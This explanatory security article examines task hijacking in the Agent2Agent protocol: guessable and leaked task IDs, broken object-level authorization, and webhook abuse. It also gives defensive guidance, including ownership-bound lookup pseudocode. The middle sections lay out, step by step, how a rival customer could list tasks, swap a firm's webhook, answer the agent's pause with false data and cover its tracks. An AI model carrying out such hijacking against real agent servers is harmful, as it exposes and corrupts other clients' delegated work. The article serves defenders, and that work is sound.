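# Task hijacking and webhook abuse in the Agent2Agent protocol

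## How A2A tracks long-running work and reports results

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets one AI agent send work to another over the web and get the result later. Here, an AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a job in several steps, often calling other software. The two agents usually belong to different companies and run on different software. A2A gives them a common set of requests, a shared record of each piece of work, and a way to report back when the work takes days.

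The protocol has two roles. The client agent is the program that delegates the work, and the remote agent accepts the work and does it. Clients reach the remote agent through its A2A server. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, describes the remote agent as opaque, meaning that the client sees what it returns but not its reasoning, memory or tools. Before any work starts, the client reads the remote agent's Agent Card, a file that lists its skills, addresses, optional features and the ways a client can log in. After that, the client has little information to rely on. Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, lists the card, a task ID and the states that the task passes through.

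For example, a purchasing firm that is about to sign with a new valve supplier might have its agent ask a supplier-vetting agent, which another company runs as a paid service, to check the supplier first. The check takes two days, pauses once because the vetting agent needs a detail from the firm, and ends with a message to a web address that the firm supplied. The possible intruder is another customer of the vetting agent who wants to know whom the firm is about to buy from, or wants the check to come out differently.

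### Versions and requirement words

Google announced A2A on April 9, 2025, and in June gave it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members. Version 1.0, the first stable release, came out on March 12, 2026. A month later, the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported production use in several industries. Ghumare dates the project's move into the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation directs, to August 17, 2026. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced the move ten days after that date.

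As of November 12, 2026, Rijo lists 1.0.1 as the stable release and 1.1 as a release candidate. Clients and servers compare only the first two numbers of a version, so the rules below are those of version 1.0. A server must still treat a request that names no version as a 0.3 request, and the project's software libraries include a 0.3 compatibility mode, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, the second part of the same guide.

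A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses three capitalized words as internet standards do: MUST marks required behavior, SHOULD marks recommended behavior, and MAY marks an option. When sending a task update to a client's web address, the remote agent MUST attempt delivery at least once, SHOULD give up on an unanswered request after a reasonable time (10 to 30 seconds is suggested), and MAY try again after a failure. A server that skips a SHOULD still conforms to the standard, so a client that depends on a SHOULD for its safety has to check whether that particular server follows it. A MUST is stronger, but a server's code may still fail to implement it.

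### The task and its states

A remote agent can answer a simple request with a single message. For anything longer, its server creates a task, which is the record of one piece of delegated work. The record holds a task ID, a current status, the outputs (called "artifacts" in the specification) and usually a history of the messages between the two agents. The server generates the task ID, and the client cannot choose it. Most tasks also have a context ID, which groups several tasks and messages into one conversation. If the purchasing firm later asks for a check on the valve maker's parent company, it can send the same context ID, and the new task can draw on the earlier exchange.

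A client can continue a task by sending only the task ID, and the server MUST infer the context ID from it. If the client also sends a context ID that does not match the task's, the server MUST reject the message.

A new task is normally *submitted* and then *working*. From there it can pause or end.

- Interrupted states are pauses. In *input-required* the task waits for more information from the client. In *auth-required* it waits for authentication: Ghumare describes a remote agent that has reached a step it cannot take without a credential or a human's approval.
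- Terminal states are ends: *completed*, *failed*, *canceled* and *rejected*. The last means that the remote agent decided not to do the work, either at the outset or after it had started. A task in a terminal state accepts no more messages, and the server answers any attempt with an error.

A task in an interrupted state is paused until someone sends a message, and the content of that message shapes the rest of the work, so an intruder who can send it could redirect the task. A completed task can no longer change course, but an intruder with access to it could still read its history and outputs for as long as the server keeps them.

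### Three ways to follow a task

A client can send a request and wait for the answer, but the specification is inconsistent about whether this works. One passage requires the `SendMessage` operation to return immediately, while another makes it wait by default until the task is interrupted or terminal. The second passage is more detailed, and Ghumare reads the rule that way. Holding a connection open is impractical for a task that takes two days, so a client can set `returnImmediately` to make the server reply as soon as it has created the task. The client then has three ways to track the task.

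Polling is the simplest way to track a task. The client periodically calls `GetTask` with the task ID and receives the current state and outputs. This works from behind a restrictive firewall because the client makes every connection. However, polling wastes requests when nothing has changed, and the client learns of a change only at its next call.

A client can get updates faster by streaming. It calls `SubscribeToTask`, and the server keeps the connection open and sends each update as it happens. The first item on the stream is the whole task in its current state, so the client doesn't miss changes made between an earlier `GetTask` call and the start of the stream. Several streams can run on one task at once, and each MUST carry the same events in the same order. According to the specification, this lets colleagues watch the same job from different screens. However, a client that disconnects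 and reconnects may permanently miss some status messages.

With push notifications, the client supplies a webhook, a web address that receives an HTTP POST (a request that carries data to a server) when something happens. The remote agent POSTs task updates to that address, so the client needs no open connection between updates. A2A Protocol's *Streaming & Asynchronous Operations in A2A*, a guide to the 2025 versions, recommends push notifications for tasks that last minutes, hours or days, and for clients such as phones that cannot stay connected. Streaming and push notifications are both optional, and the Agent Card states whether a remote agent supports them.

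Version 1.0 has eleven operations in all.

| Operation | What it does | What the caller supplies |
|---|---|---|
| `SendMessage` | Starts a task or continues one | A message, with a task ID if the task exists |
| `SendStreamingMessage` | The same, with updates on a stream | The same |
| `GetTask` | Returns a task's state, outputs and history | Task ID |
| `ListTasks` | Returns the tasks visible to the caller, at most 100 a page | Nothing, or filters such as a context ID |
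| `SubscribeToTask` | Opens a stream on an unfinished task | Task ID |
| `CancelTask` | Requests that the server stop a task | Task ID |
| `CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig` | Registers a webhook for a task | Task ID and webhook address |
| `GetTaskPushNotificationConfig` | Returns one stored registration | Task ID and registration ID |
| `ListTaskPushNotificationConfigs` | Returns all registrations for a task | Task ID |
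| `DeleteTaskPushNotificationConfig` | Removes a registration | Task ID and registration ID |
| `GetExtendedAgentCard` | Returns a fuller Agent Card to a logged-in client | Nothing |

Clients can send these requests using JSON-RPC, gRPC or plain HTTP with JSON, and the three MUST be equivalent in function. Write-ups from 2025 use older names, such as `message/send` for `SendMessage` and `tasks/get` for `GetTask`. `ListTasks` is new in 1.0. Ghumare points out that before it existed, a client that lost its task IDs also lost the work. Cancellation is not guaranteed to succeed, since the task may have already finished or reached a stage where the remote agent cannot stop it.

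### What the client registers

The stored record of a webhook is the notification configuration. Besides its own ID and the ID of the task it belongs to, it has these fields:

| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `url` | Yes | The webhook address |
| `token` | No | A string unique to this task or session |
| `authentication`: `scheme` | Yes, if the client includes `authentication` | The method of HTTP authentication, such as Bearer or Basic |
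| `authentication`: `credentials` | No | The secret to send by that method |

The credentials are a secret that the vetting agent's server presents to the firm's webhook when it calls back. The firm makes up this secret, or takes one that the webhook already accepts, and gives it to the vetting agent. It is separate from whatever the firm uses to log in to the vetting agent. A2A Protocol's 2025 guide describes the token as a string that the client generates and the server SHOULD send back with each notification, so that the webhook can match the notification to the right task.

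A client can register a webhook in its first message or by calling `CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig` on a running task. If it uses the first message, it leaves the task ID empty because no task exists yet, and the webhook is active from the start. A task can have several configurations, and each one lasts until the task completes or somebody deletes it. Adding a second address to a running task therefore doesn't replace the first.

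### A two-day check, message by message

On Monday morning, the purchasing firm's agent fetches the vetting agent's card, which lists support for push notifications. The purchasing agent logs in and calls `SendMessage` with the supplier's name and a request for a report on ownership, finances and sanctions. It sets `returnImmediately` and attaches a notification configuration: a URL on the firm's domain, a token, the Bearer authentication scheme, and a secret created only for this task.

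The vetting agent's server creates a task, stores the configuration and replies with the task record, which contains the new task ID and context ID and the state *submitted*. The firm's agent saves both IDs and closes the connection. For the next two days, the webhook is the only thing running on the firm's side that waits for the vetting agent.

On Tuesday the vetting agent finds two companies with nearly the same name. It moves the task to *input-required* and attaches a question asking which registration number is correct. The server POSTs this update to the webhook, with the firm's secret in the Authorization header. The body contains the task ID, the context ID, the new state and the question. The webhook replies with a success code, which it MUST do to acknowledge receipt.

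The firm's agent looks up the number and calls `SendMessage` again with the task ID and context ID from Monday. Those identifiers attach the answer to the paused check. The task goes back to *working*.

On Wednesday the vetting agent finishes its report, adds it to the task as an output, and moves the task to *completed*. It then sends another POST to the webhook. In version 1.0, the body of that POST is the whole task, a message, a change of status, or a new output. The firm's agent may therefore receive the complete report in the notification, or learn only that the task is complete and call `GetTask` for the rest. The 2025 guide treats calling `GetTask` as typical. This takes one more request, but the report then arrives over a connection that the firm's agent opened itself.

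If the webhook is slow to acknowledge a notification, the server may send it again. The specification allows for this and recommends that clients act only once on duplicate notifications. Without this safeguard, a firm whose agent orders valves whenever it receives a "completed" notification would order them twice.

While the check runs, the vetting company's server stores the task, the webhook address and the secret so that the check can survive a restart. Ghumare warns that the default in-memory task store is suitable for samples but not for customers' work, and that a webhook registration held in memory is lost when the operator deploys new software mid-task. A well-run server will therefore keep tasks and webhook registrations in a database, where they can remain for days after any single connection or login ends.

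### Who is calling, and what the caller may do

The vetting agent's other customer has a paid account and valid credentials, so the server has to check both who is calling (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). Under the A2A Protocol specification, a server MUST refuse a request with missing or invalid credentials, and it MUST also refuse one from an authenticated client that lacks the necessary permission. One of the specification's examples of the second case is an attempt to access a task that another user created.

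Authentication doesn't stop the other customer, because that customer is who it claims to be. If it calls `GetTask` with the ID of the valve check, only an authorization check can keep it from getting the report. In that check, the server tests whether this authenticated caller may act on this task. The *auth-required* state is separate. It concerns something the remote agent lacks partway through the work, so a task can reach it even if the client logged in correctly at the start.

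An attacker could target three assets in this exchange. The first is the task. Anyone who can act on it can read the supplier's name and the findings, answer Tuesday's question with the wrong registration number, or cancel the check just before the signing.

The second is the remote agent's network position. The vetting company's server sends a POST from inside the company's network to whatever address a customer has put in the `url` field. Machines that refuse connections from the public internet may accept one from inside that network. Here the intruder doesn't need access to anyone else's task, because any customer can start its own task and register an address.

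The third is the client's trust in a notification. The firm's webhook has to be reachable from outside so that the vetting agent can call it, and on Wednesday the firm's agent is expecting a POST reporting that the supplier passed. If somebody else sends that POST first and the firm's agent accepts it, the firm signs with the supplier before the vetting is finished.

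## How task identifiers are guessed, leaked or reused

The vetting agent's other customer needs the valve check's task ID to read or change that task. If the server's authorization check is missing or faulty, the ID is all that customer needs.

### What the specification requires of an ID

The A2A Protocol specification requires the server to give each new task a unique ID. If a client includes a task ID in a message, the ID MUST belong to an existing task. If it doesn't, the server MUST return a `TaskNotFoundError`.

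Task IDs must be unique, which means only that no two tasks share one. A server that numbers its tasks 1, 2, 3 meets the requirement, and anyone can predict its next ID. The field's description suggests a better option, the UUID: "Unique identifier (e.g. UUID)". A UUID is a 128-bit number that software can generate without consulting a central registry. Google Cloud's *Task*, a reference page for the same data structure, has the same wording. But the UUID is only an example, and some kinds are fairly predictable. The rules for task IDs set no minimum length and don't require randomness.

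### When clients chose the IDs

In the first version of the protocol, clients chose the task IDs. A2A's first documentation (2025) describes a call named `tasks/send`, which carried this ID and could start a new task, resume an interrupted one or reopen a completed one. The server could tell a new task from an existing one only by looking up the ID.

Clients chose the task IDs, which made collisions dangerous. If two customers both number their tasks from 1, the second customer's opening message looks like a continuation of the first customer's task, and a server that doesn't compare the callers will treat it as one. An attacker could also cause a collision on purpose by opening a task under the ID that the purchasing firm was about to use. The firm's request would then go into the attacker's task. The documentation's examples used random UUIDs, which make accidental collisions very unlikely,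 but clients didn't have to use them.

In *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol*, an early threat model, Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025) covered a related problem, in which an attacker captures a `tasks/send` request and sends it again. They proposed adding a nonce (a value the client uses only once), a timestamp and a message authentication code, which shows that nobody has altered the request. These measures help a server recognize a repeated request, but they don't help when two honest clients happen to pick the same ID.

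By the end of May 2025, version 0.2.1 of the A2A Protocol described the task ID as server-generated. But on July 1, njbrake (2025), a contributor to the official Python library, reported in *fix: client should not specify taskId if it doesn't exist* that the library still accepted unknown IDs from clients, and that a task started this way could miss its push notifications. Another contributor replied that newer code had solved the notification problem, but agreed that an unknown ID should cause an error. The project merged the fix on July 21 and released it in version 0.2.16 of the library.

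### How long guessing takes

Suppose that a server picks IDs at random from *N* possible values and has *L* live tasks. Each guess then hits a task with probability *L*/*N*, so an attacker needs about *N*/*L* guesses on average. At *g* guesses per second:

expected seconds to a hit = *N* / (*L* × *g*)

A random 32-bit ID has about 4.3 billion possible values. With 1,000 live tasks and 1,000 guesses a second, an attacker can expect to guess a live task's ID in about 72 minutes. The most common random UUID, version 4, has 122 random bits (the other six mark the format), which gives about 5.3 × 10^36 values. Even with a million live tasks and 10,000 guesses a second, guessing one would take about 1.7 × 10^19 years on average.

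| Random ID | 1,000 live tasks, 1,000 guesses a second | 1 million live tasks, 10,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 72 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 characters (lowercase letters and digits) | 33 days | 5 minutes |
| 64 bits | 585,000 years | 58 years |
| UUID version 4 (122 bits) | 1.7 × 10^23 years | 1.7 × 10^19 years |

The second column is worse for the defender because a busy server has more task IDs that a guess could match. An attacker can guess a valid eight-character ID within minutes on a large service, even though that length looks safe on a small one.

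These are the times to guess any one task's identifier. The other customer wants a particular task, so *L* is 1, and searching the whole 32-bit space at 1,000 guesses a second would take up to 50 days. The valve check would probably have finished by then, though its report might still be on the server.

Rate limits only partly protect against guessing. The specification recommends them for all operations (as a SHOULD) but does not require them. A limit of one guess a second per account stretches the 72 minutes to 50 days, but an attacker who can open 50 accounts cuts that to one day. Longer IDs are a much easier fix, because every extra random bit doubles the attacker's work.

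### Counters and time-based UUIDs

The formula fails when IDs follow a pattern, such as a counter. If the other customer starts its own task and receives the ID 48213, it may need only one guess, 48212, to find another valid ID.

The weakness of time-based UUIDs is less obvious. A version 1 UUID combines a clock reading, in steps of 100 nanoseconds, with a sequence number and a machine identifier, often the hardware address of the network card. The last two usually stay the same between tasks on the same machine, so the attacker can copy them from the ID of its own task and only has to guess the clock reading. There are 10 million possible readings in a second. If the attacker knows the second in which the firm submitted its check, it can try them all in under three hours at 1,000 guesses a second. If it knows only the minute, the search takes up to a week.

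The newer version 7 also starts with a timestamp, but only to the millisecond, and leaves up to 74 bits for random data. If those bits really are random, guessing an ID is still impractical. However, anyone who sees the ID can tell when the task began.

RFC 9562, the 2024 internet standard that defines UUIDs, warns against assuming that they are hard to guess. It forbids using them as security capabilities, which are identifiers that give access to whoever holds them. Even version 4 UUIDs can be predictable if the random number generator is weak. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security company Mindgard, recommends a cryptographically secure generator and advises against UUIDs that encode a time or a hardware address. This advice was written for tasks in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, but it applies equally to A2A.

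### How an unguessable ID leaks

Even when a task ID has 122 random bits, every request about the task has to include it, and each system that handles the request may keep a copy of the ID.

The plain HTTP version of A2A puts the task ID in the web address. A client reads a task with `GET /tasks/{id}` and cancels it with `POST /tasks/{id}:cancel`. Encryption hides the address in transit, but the server and any gateway that decrypts the traffic commonly write addresses to their access logs. JSON-RPC and gRPC put the ID in the request body, which access logs usually leave out. The choice of format therefore affects how many of a company's staff and suppliers can see task IDs.

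The A2A Protocol specification forbids logging credentials and personal data unless the data is required and properly protected. It doesn't list task IDs as prohibited data, and engineers have good reason to log them, since an ID is the easiest way to trace a failed job.

Error messages also spread task IDs. The specification's sample response for a missing task repeats the task ID in the error details, and its gRPC sample also includes it in the readable message. This reveals nothing new to the caller, who already knows the ID, but other people may see it if the client's software forwards the error to a monitoring service or somebody pastes it into a support ticket. Mindgard lists logs, tickets and stack traces (the technical details a program prints when it crashes) as places where such identifiers usually turn up. It adds that an ID in a language model's context will be even harder to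 contain, because the model can repeat it in its output.

A message can also carry the IDs of other tasks, since clients SHOULD use the `referenceTaskIds` field to point to related work. When the purchasing firm orders a check on the valve maker's parent company, it would list the first check's task ID there. If the server stores that message in the new task's history and the firm later lets an outside auditor read that task, the auditor also learns the first task's ID.

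Push notifications send the task ID and context ID outside the server. A2A recommends HTTPS for webhook addresses (a SHOULD) but does not require it, so a client that registers an unencrypted address exposes both IDs and the update itself to anyone who can watch the connection. The webhook may also belong to someone other than the client. A2A's first documentation expected a separate notification service to receive the updates and pass them on, perhaps to a message queue or an email inbox, and each of these keeps its own copies.

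### Reuse after a task has been purged

Servers don't have to keep tasks forever. The specification lists "already completed and purged" among the possible reasons for a `TaskNotFoundError`. It doesn't state whether an ID must stay unique after its task has been purged. The natural reading of "unique" rules out reuse, but a programmer could easily check a new ID only against the tasks still in the database.

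A server that keeps its tasks and its counter in memory can reuse identifiers by accident. After a restart, the tasks are gone and the counter begins again at 1, while clients still hold the old numbers. A client that polls for its old task 17 is then asking for another client's task. Retrying a cancellation is worse because it would stop the new task, and a client that received no answer may well retry, since canceling twice is supposed to be harmless. If the server deleted the old task but left its notification configuration in storage, updates about the new task would go to the previous client's webhook.

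Checking authorization prevents most of this between different customers, but it doesn't help when both tasks belong to the same customer. Suppose the purchasing firm's old and new checks share an ID, and a delayed "completed" notification from the old check arrives while the new one is running. The firm's webhook MUST validate that the task ID matches an expected task, but the delayed notification passes that validation.

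A server that assigns random UUIDs can avoid reusing IDs without keeping a record of past ones. If it creates a trillion tasks, the chance that any two receive the same version 4 UUID is about one in ten trillion. With random 32-bit IDs, a repeat becomes more likely than not after about 77,000 tasks.

### Whether a secret ID can be the only protection

There is a reasonable argument for letting the ID itself grant access. *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025), by the code-scanning company Semgrep, predicts a revival of capability-based access control, in which a program holds a handle that opens only one resource. Semgrep argues that this suits language models because attackers can easily trick them into misusing their permissions. An attacker might talk an agent logged in as the purchasing firm into opening any of the firm's tasks, but an agent holding a handle to a single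 task can misuse only that one.

However, a bare task ID is a poor capability. The same string works for reading the report and for canceling the check, so a client can't grant read access alone. A2A has no operation for changing a task's ID, so the client can't lock out somebody who has found it. Semgrep's version also assumes that resources are "aware" of who has access to them, and a string in a log file can't provide that awareness.

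The A2A specification requires servers to make an authorization check on every request. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 1.0, describes tasks as bound to an authenticated caller from creation. This slightly overstates the specification, which leaves each agent to define its own authorization model. It also assumes that callers are authenticated, although the Agent Card fields that declare a login method are optional.

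MCP has had to deal with callers that can't be identified. Bansal and Chang (2025), in *Tasks*, proposed a task ID that a client could use to fetch a result later, and Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) added it as an experimental feature that November. As in A2A, the receiver of the request generates the ID. Servers were supposed to bind each task to an "authorization context", but they could decide how. Within two weeks, the developer kevinswiber (2025) asked in *Questions about MCP Tasks* why this binding applied only to tasks when other parts of the protocol needed it too.

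In April 2026, Chang and McCaffrey (2026) proposed a redesign of MCP tasks in *SEP-2663*. They wrote that in many cases a server can't bind a task to a caller, which leaves the task ID as "the only line of defense". MCP was also dropping sessions, so servers couldn't tie tasks to those either. Without a login or a session, a server can recognize a secret ID that a client presents, but it can't tell which other IDs belong to that client. It therefore can't safely list the client's tasks, and the proposal removed the operation that did so. The proposal let servers treat the ID as a bearer token (a secret that works for anyone who has it) and required enough randomness that outsiders can't guess it.

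Their proposal also contained a rule that servers MUST authenticate and authorize every task request, which is hard to do when callers have no identity. Mindgard found that the text MCP published on July 28, 2026 omitted this rule but kept the other three security points word for word. It thinks the omission was a mistake and reported it to the maintainers.

| | A2A 1.0 | MCP proposal, April 2026 | MCP text, July 2026 |
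|---|---|---|---|
| Who generates the ID | Server | Server | Server |
| Must the ID be hard to guess? | No rule | MUST | MUST |
| Authorization check on each request | MUST | MUST | No rule for tasks |
| Can clients list tasks? | Yes | No | No |

Mindgard argues that MCP's core rule against sending data to unauthorized parties does not cover tasks. The rule is about whether an access token was issued for this server, and a server can verify the token correctly and still hand one user's task to another. MCP also makes leaks more likely because, over HTTP, Chang and McCaffrey's design requires clients to copy the task ID into a header called `Mcp-Name` so that load balancers can send each request to the right machine. This exposes the ID to those intermediaries, even though it may be the only thing protecting the task.

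An A2A server that requires no login is less protected than either table column suggests. It can't check who is calling, so the task ID is its only protection, and A2A doesn't require that ID to be hard to guess.

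## Reading, resuming and canceling another client's task

Suppose the vetting agent's other customer has found the valve check's task ID in a shared log, and the server looks up tasks by ID without checking that the caller is the client that created them. That customer can then use every operation that takes a task ID on the valve check, just as the purchasing firm can.

### What each operation gives an intruder

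| Operation | What the intruder gains | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| `GetTask` | The state, outputs and history | As long as the server keeps the task |
| `SendMessage`, `SendStreamingMessage` | Influence over the work, and a copy of the task in the reply | Until the task reaches a terminal state |
| `CancelTask` | The power to stop the work | Until a terminal state |
| `SubscribeToTask` | A live copy of every update | Until a terminal state |
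| `CreateTaskPushNotificationConfig` | A copy of later updates, sent to the intruder's own address | Until the task completes or somebody deletes the configuration |
| `GetTaskPushNotificationConfig`, `ListTaskPushNotificationConfigs` | The owner's webhook address, and possibly its secret | As long as the server keeps the configuration |
| `DeleteTaskPushNotificationConfig` | The power to stop the owner's notifications | As long as the server keeps the configuration |

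`GetTask` doesn't change the task, so the firm has nothing to notice. A call on Monday gives the intruder the supplier's name, and a call on Wednesday gives the findings. A caller that sets no limit on the message history may get all of it. Outputs can also be links. In one example in the A2A Protocol specification, the output is a link to a stored file, with a token in the link. If that token grants access to the file, an intruder who has copied the link may still be able to open the file after the operator fixes the authorization check.

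`SendMessage` can do more damage. If the task is waiting in *input-required*, the server treats the intruder's message as the answer. A message's `role` field distinguishes the client from the agent, but no field identifies which client sent it, so the intruder's answer looks like the firm's own in the history. Agents MAY also accept messages while a task is still *working*, so the intruder might not have to wait for a pause. The reply to `SendMessage` can contain the task with all its outputs, so a server that protects `GetTask` but not `SendMessage` still gives away the report.

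An intruder can also interfere with a task in *auth-required*. Agents SHOULD accept messages in that state so that the client can negotiate, correct or reject the request for authorization. An intruder could therefore reject a step that the firm wanted to approve. It should be harder for an intruder to approve a step, because the agent MUST arrange to receive credentials through a separate channel unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and a human's approval counts as a credential here. A remote agent that accepts a typed "approved" without such an agreement breaks this rule and lets anyone who can message it approve the step.

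When a task is canceled with `CancelTask`, the firm loses whatever work the agent has done on it, because a canceled task can't resume. The reply includes the updated task, so canceling can also reveal information.

By calling `SubscribeToTask`, the intruder receives the task and every later update. Colleagues may legitimately follow the same task, so a second stream isn't suspicious in itself. The task record doesn't list subscribers, so the firm can't use it to check who is following.

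Unlike a stream, a notification configuration lasts after the connection drops, so the intruder can register its own webhook, log out and keep receiving updates until the task completes. The firm can't see an intruder's stream, but it can find the extra webhook if its agent calls `ListTaskPushNotificationConfigs` and looks for addresses that it didn't register.

Once a task reaches a terminal state, an intruder can no longer change the result or open a new stream. `GetTask` still works because clients need it to fetch the final report, so a completed task is the best target for an intruder who only wants to read. The specification recommends (SHOULD) that agents have a data retention policy but sets no maximum period.

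### When a server lists everyone's tasks

`ListTasks` doesn't require a task ID. The server MUST return only tasks visible to the authenticated client, even when the request contains no filters. If a server doesn't enforce this restriction, an attacker can list other clients' tasks without guessing their IDs or searching logs for them.

The intruder can then use the operation's filters to request only tasks in *input-required*, which are waiting for an answer, and set `includeArtifacts` to get their outputs. The server returns the most recently updated tasks first. The intruder has no realistic chance of guessing even one random UUID, but at 100 tasks a page and one request a second, it could copy a million tasks in under three hours.

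Even a server that restricts the list correctly can leak information through `totalSize`, the field in each reply that gives the number of tasks available across all pages. If the server counts the whole table instead of the caller's own tasks, every customer can see how much business the vetting company has.

### How an intruder could take over the valve check

On Monday afternoon, the other customer calls `ListTasks` on a server that doesn't restrict the results. It finds the purchasing firm's task and reads the supplier's name in the history. It then calls `ListTaskPushNotificationConfigs`, which returns the firm's webhook address, along with the token and the Bearer secret unless the server masks them. The other customer copies these details, deletes the firm's configuration and registers its own address.

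On Tuesday the vetting agent pauses to ask which of the two similarly named companies is the right one. The server sends the question to its only registered webhook, the intruder's. The intruder calls `SendMessage` with the registration number of the wrong company, which has a clean record. The task goes back to *working*. The intruder then re-registers the firm's original address, token and secret.

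On Wednesday the firm receives a "completed" notification from the real server, with the correct secret and the expected task ID. Its agent calls `GetTask` and downloads a real report about the wrong company. The intruder hasn't forged a notification or altered the report, so the firm's usual notification checks would find nothing wrong.

The task's history might reveal the intruder. Whoever writes a message creates its `messageId`, so the firm's agent can keep a list of the IDs it has used. If the history contains a client message with an unfamiliar ID, somebody else has written to the task. This check can't detect an intruder who only reads. It can also miss one who writes, because the remote agent decides which messages to keep in the history.

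### Broken object-level authorization

Security engineers call this flaw broken object-level authorization, or BOLA, and it is not specific to AI agents. OWASP (2023), a nonprofit that works on software security, puts it first in its list of security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. It advises considering an authorization check on the object in "every function that accesses a data source using an ID from the user." *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10*, published by ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security professionals, traces the flaw to servers that don't fully track a client's state and rely on the IDs that the client sends; A2A clients have to send such IDs.

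MITRE's *CWE-639*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, covers much of the same ground under the name "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". According to MITRE, the attacker is likely to be an authenticated user, as the vetting agent's other customer is. The entry's example is a program that shows each user a list of their own invoices and then fetches the chosen one by its number:

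`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = @id`

A website that lists only a user's own invoices may still return someone else's if the user sends a different invoice number. An A2A server has the same flaw if it restricts `ListTasks` to the caller's tasks but doesn't apply that restriction to `GetTask`.

MITRE's first remedy, checking the user's permission on every access to a record, is the only one of its three that works well here. An A2A server can't keep the key out of the client's control, because the client has to name the task. Encrypting or signing the ID would make it harder to guess or alter, but somebody who copied a valid ID from a log could still use it.

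### What section 13.1 requires

Section 13.1 of the A2A Protocol specification makes that remedy mandatory. Servers MUST check authorization on every request and MUST limit results to what the caller may access. Ghumare concludes from this that having a task ID should not be enough to grant access.

An agent may base its authorization model on the individual user, a role, a project, an organization or custom rules, and it SHOULD document its choice. This flexibility is reasonable for a protocol that serves both one-person tools and large companies, but it means that one conforming server may let any of a firm's employees cancel the valve check while another lets only the employee who ordered it. The firm can't tell from the Agent Card's standard fields which rule a server applies, so it has to read the vendor's documentation or ask.

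Section 13.1 also omits `SendMessage`, the operation that lets an intruder redirect the work, from its list of operations that need restricting. The list names `ListTasks`, `GetTask` and "task-related operations", with canceling, subscribing and notification configurations as the examples. The general rule about every request does cover `SendMessage`, and the operation's definition includes an error for a task that is "not accessible". But a programmer who implements the list item by item could protect every operation except `SendMessage`.

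### Checking ownership without reading the record first

Under section 13.1, the authorization check MUST happen "before any database queries or operations that could leak information" about resources outside the caller's scope. But the server stores a task's owner in the task's record, so it apparently has to read the record before it can decide whether the caller may read it.

Many programs fetch the task by ID, compare its owner with the caller and discard the task if the two differ. This can work, but the program briefly holds another client's task, and a later change to the code could log it, cache it or mention it in an error message. The extra step may also make the reply measurably slower when the task exists.

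A better way is to search for the task by both ID and owner in a single query. MITRE's faulty query needs only a second condition, such as `AND owner = @caller`. The database then returns nothing whether the task belongs to another client or doesn't exist, and the server never loads the other client's record. This fits the wording of section 13.1, which restricts only queries that could leak information.

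The owner's identity has to come from the caller's verified login. The server should store that identity with each task it creates, and every later lookup should use the identity from the new request's login.

Notification configurations need the same care because they have their own IDs. Suppose the intruder sends its own task ID with the ID of the firm's configuration. A server that checks the task and then fetches the configuration by its ID alone would return the firm's webhook address. The server therefore has to match both the task ID and the configuration ID when it fetches the configuration.

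### "Not authorized" or "does not exist"

The specification gives conflicting instructions about how to refuse. Section 3.3.2 requires a server to return an authorization error when an authenticated client lacks permission. It suggests HTTP status code 403 (forbidden) and gives "attempting to access a task created by another user" as an example. The same section also requires a not-found error, with code 404, when a task "does not exist or is not accessible" to the client. The other customer's request for the valve check fits both descriptions.

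Two further rules support returning a 404: servers MUST NOT reveal the existence of resources that the client may not access, and they SHOULD NOT distinguish "does not exist" from "not authorized". A 403 for the valve check would confirm that the task exists. Ghumare calls such a difference in replies an "enumeration oracle", because an attacker can try many IDs and learn which ones are real. This matters most on servers with short or sequential IDs.

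The 403 is still useful in two situations. If an auditor is allowed to read the valve check but not cancel it, an authorization error on `CancelTask` reveals nothing, because the auditor already knows the task exists. The error also reveals nothing if an account is not allowed to use an operation at all, provided the server refuses before looking up any task. A server that limits the 403 to these situations can follow every rule in the section except the example about another user's task.

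The order of the checks matters as well. If the other customer tries to cancel the valve check after it has finished, a server that looks at the state first will return `TaskNotCancelableError`. That reveals both that the task exists and that it has ended. A message to a finished task, or one with the wrong context ID, can leak the same way. The server should therefore check access before anything else about the task:

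```
function find_task(request, action):
    caller = authenticate(request)       # stop here if the login is invalid
    task = database.find_one(
        id    = request.task_id,         # comes from the caller
        owner = caller.account_id)       # comes from the verified login
    if task is None:
        raise TaskNotFoundError          # no such task, or somebody else's
    if action not in allowed_actions(caller, task):
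        raise AuthorizationError         # may see the task, but not do this
    return task                          # only now look at its state
```

Every operation on an existing task would call this function, including `SendMessage` when the message contains a task ID. `ListTasks` would use the same owner condition to select and count rows.

This design makes monitoring slightly harder. Agents SHOULD log authorization denials, but the single lookup fails the same way for an attempted intrusion and a mistyped ID. To distinguish them, an operator can run a second lookup after sending the reply, when the result can no longer affect what the caller sees.

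### Colleagues who share a task

The pseudocode assumes that each task has one owner, but often several people need access to the same task. The purchasing firm's buyer may start the valve check, while a lawyer needs to read the report and a manager needs the power to cancel the check. If the owner is the buyer's personal account, the lawyer and the manager have no access. If the owner is the whole company, every employee with access to the vetting service can cancel the check or respond to its requests for input.

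A server can solve this by replacing the owner condition with a list of who may see the task and recording separately what each of them may do. At a minimum, it should treat reading, sending messages, canceling and managing webhooks as separate permissions. The lawyer who needs only the report has no reason to receive the webhook's secret. A2A has no operation for sharing a task with a colleague, so the vetting company would have to offer this on its own website or through an extension.

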